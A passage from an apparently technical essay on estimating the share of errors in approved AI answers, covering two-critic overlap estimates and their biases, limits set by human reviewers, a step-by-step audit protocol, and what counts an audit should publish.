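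The range and the guarantee both require the critics' chances of catching an error to be independent. If the data also contain 50 errors that neither critic can detect, perhaps because they are omissions that leave nothing to quote, the counts are still 60, 50 and 30 and the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 150. If the critics both catch the same error $k$ times as often as independent critics would, the formula gives the true number of errors divided by $k$. Errors that are easy for one critic tend to be easy for the other, so $k$ is usually above 1.

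Three tests with a known number of errors show how large the effect can be. The first compares reviews of the 55 wrong Django patches by Claude Opus at medium effort and Claude Haiku at high effort. The other two use the 207 of Metzger's translations that the model panel judged to have a major error. One compares a panel of strong scoring models with a panel of weaker ones. The other compares two very different signals: how much of the Pali survived translation back from English, and a score combining how unusual the passage was with how much the three translations differed.

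| Pair of detectors | Found by each | Found by both | Found by either | Formula's estimate | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Haiku | 29 and 27 | 22 | 34 | 36 | 55 |
| Strong and weaker scoring panels | 169 and 127 | 122 | 174 | 176 | 207 |
| Back-translation and passage score | 139 and 147 | 128 | 158 | 160 | 207 |

In all three cases, the formula estimates that the detectors together missed only about two errors, but they actually missed 21, 33 and 49. The last pair is the most discouraging, since the two signals work in different ways and still miss the same translations. One weakness of Metzger's numbers is that the strong scoring panel used the same three models that had labelled the errors, though without the human translation to help them.

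The estimate can also be too high. If a company tells one critic to look for factual errors and the other to look for faulty reasoning, the critics will share few finds even if each catches most of the errors of its own kind. With 50 finds each and 5 shared, the formula gives 500. Accepting flaws that the critics invented also raises the estimate, because two critics rarely invent the same flaw. If checkers wrongly accept five invented flaws from each critic in the first example, the estimate becomes 65 × 55/30, or about 119.

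To apply the formula to individual errors, someone must decide when two critiques describe the same error, which is difficult when the critics word things differently. Gadrich and Katriel show that two inspectors' counts can be enough without this matching. Their estimate of the number of defects per item is the product of the inspectors' average counts divided by the covariance of their counts, which measures whether the two tend to find many defects in the same items. In simulations with 10 defects per item and detection rates of 40% and 70%, the estimate had a standard deviation of 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500.

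The method assumes that errors occur at random, at the same average rate in every answer. But most approved answers probably have no errors, and a few have several. The two critics' counts then rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the critics' skill, which makes the covariance too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is also less precise when either critic misses most errors. I would therefore use any overlap estimate as a rough minimum, and only when reviewing unflagged answers is impossible.

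### The reviewers set the limit

Every method here treats someone's judgement as the truth. If the best reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, the estimate will leave out those errors even with a perfectly random sample, a well-chosen $\lambda$ and a large overlap. More reviews narrow the interval around the estimate but don't correct this bias.

Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. The first found defects in 15 conversations and the second in 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed, and the second annotator missed nearly half of what the first found. Pólya's formula puts the total at about 17 defective conversations (15 × 9 / 8), but the real number may be higher because two people using the same instructions probably miss some of the same defects.

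The second ratings that OpenAI collected without a critic are almost a plain random sample of this kind. If they covered all the answers rated flawless, they suggest a prevalence of about 6%. But the second raters were presumably ordinary contractors, and the planted bugs showed how many errors such raters can miss. If the second raters found only half of the substantial errors and marked down no sound answers, the prevalence would be 12%. If they also marked down 3% of sound answers, it would be about 6.4%. OpenAI's figures are consistent with both cases.

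A company can test its reviewers the same way it would test a critic, using answers with known errors and answers known to be sound. It can also have a second expert spend longer reviewing part of the sample, without seeing the first verdict, to learn how many errors a longer review finds that the first one missed.

### A protocol

1. **Define the error before looking at any answers.** Decide how serious a flaw has to be, and have reviewers record severity on a scale. State which answers the estimate covers, such as all top-rated answers from one quarter.
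2. **Fix the critic and run it on everything.** Keep the same model, prompt and settings throughout, since changing them changes which answers belong to each group. If the critic gives a score, divide the answers into more than two groups. In Metzger's study, the 10% of translations that the strong scoring panel ranked worst contained 81.6% of the major errors. Concentrating errors in one group like this makes the estimate more precise.
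3. **Run a pilot.** Review about 100 answers from each group to get rough error rates, then calculate the best split for the remaining reviews. Keep a reasonable minimum in the unflagged group even if the pilot finds nothing there.
4. **Mix the groups and hide the flags.** Reviewers should first judge each answer without knowing whether the critic flagged it. Afterwards, they can see critiques, as long as answers from both groups get the same treatment.
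5. **Measure the reviewers.** Add known errors, known sound answers and invented critiques to their normal work. Have an expert recheck a random part of the sample, including answers that the first reviewer passed.
6. **Calculate the weighted estimate and its interval.** If the number of reviews is too small for the best split, take a plain random sample and use PPI++. Use Rogan–Gladen only if the critic's recall and false-flag rate come from answers like the audited ones and are far apart.
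7. **Run a second critic from another company as a check.** Since the overlap formula usually gives too low a number, a result well above the weighted estimate is a warning. Either the reviewers are missing errors or the checkers are accepting invented ones.
8. **Repeat the measurement when anything important changes.** Gulati and Wunder found that error detectors they had trained on one set of maths problems ranked answers less accurately on another, for all three models they tested and in both directions. The comparison also changed some technical settings of the models, so the new problems may not be the only cause. They recommend validating the score again after any change to the model, the data or the way answers are produced.

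### What to publish

The counts are more useful than the percentages, because readers can use them to recalculate the result. For the invented audit with the weak critic, the core of the report would fit in a small table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the data | 32,000 | 68,000 |
| Answers reviewed | 317 | 483 |
| Reviewed answers with a substantial error | 50 | 36 |

Anyone can use these six numbers to calculate a prevalence of 10.1%, with a 95% range of about 8% to 12%, and a recall of about 50%. The report should also state how the company chose the reviewed answers, what counted as a substantial error, how long reviewers spent and what they could look up. It should say how often two reviewers agreed, separately for answers they passed and answers they marked down, and give the results of the tests on known answers. If the company can't release the data, it could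 let an outside expert review a few hundred of the answers and publish how often the expert's verdicts differed from the company's.
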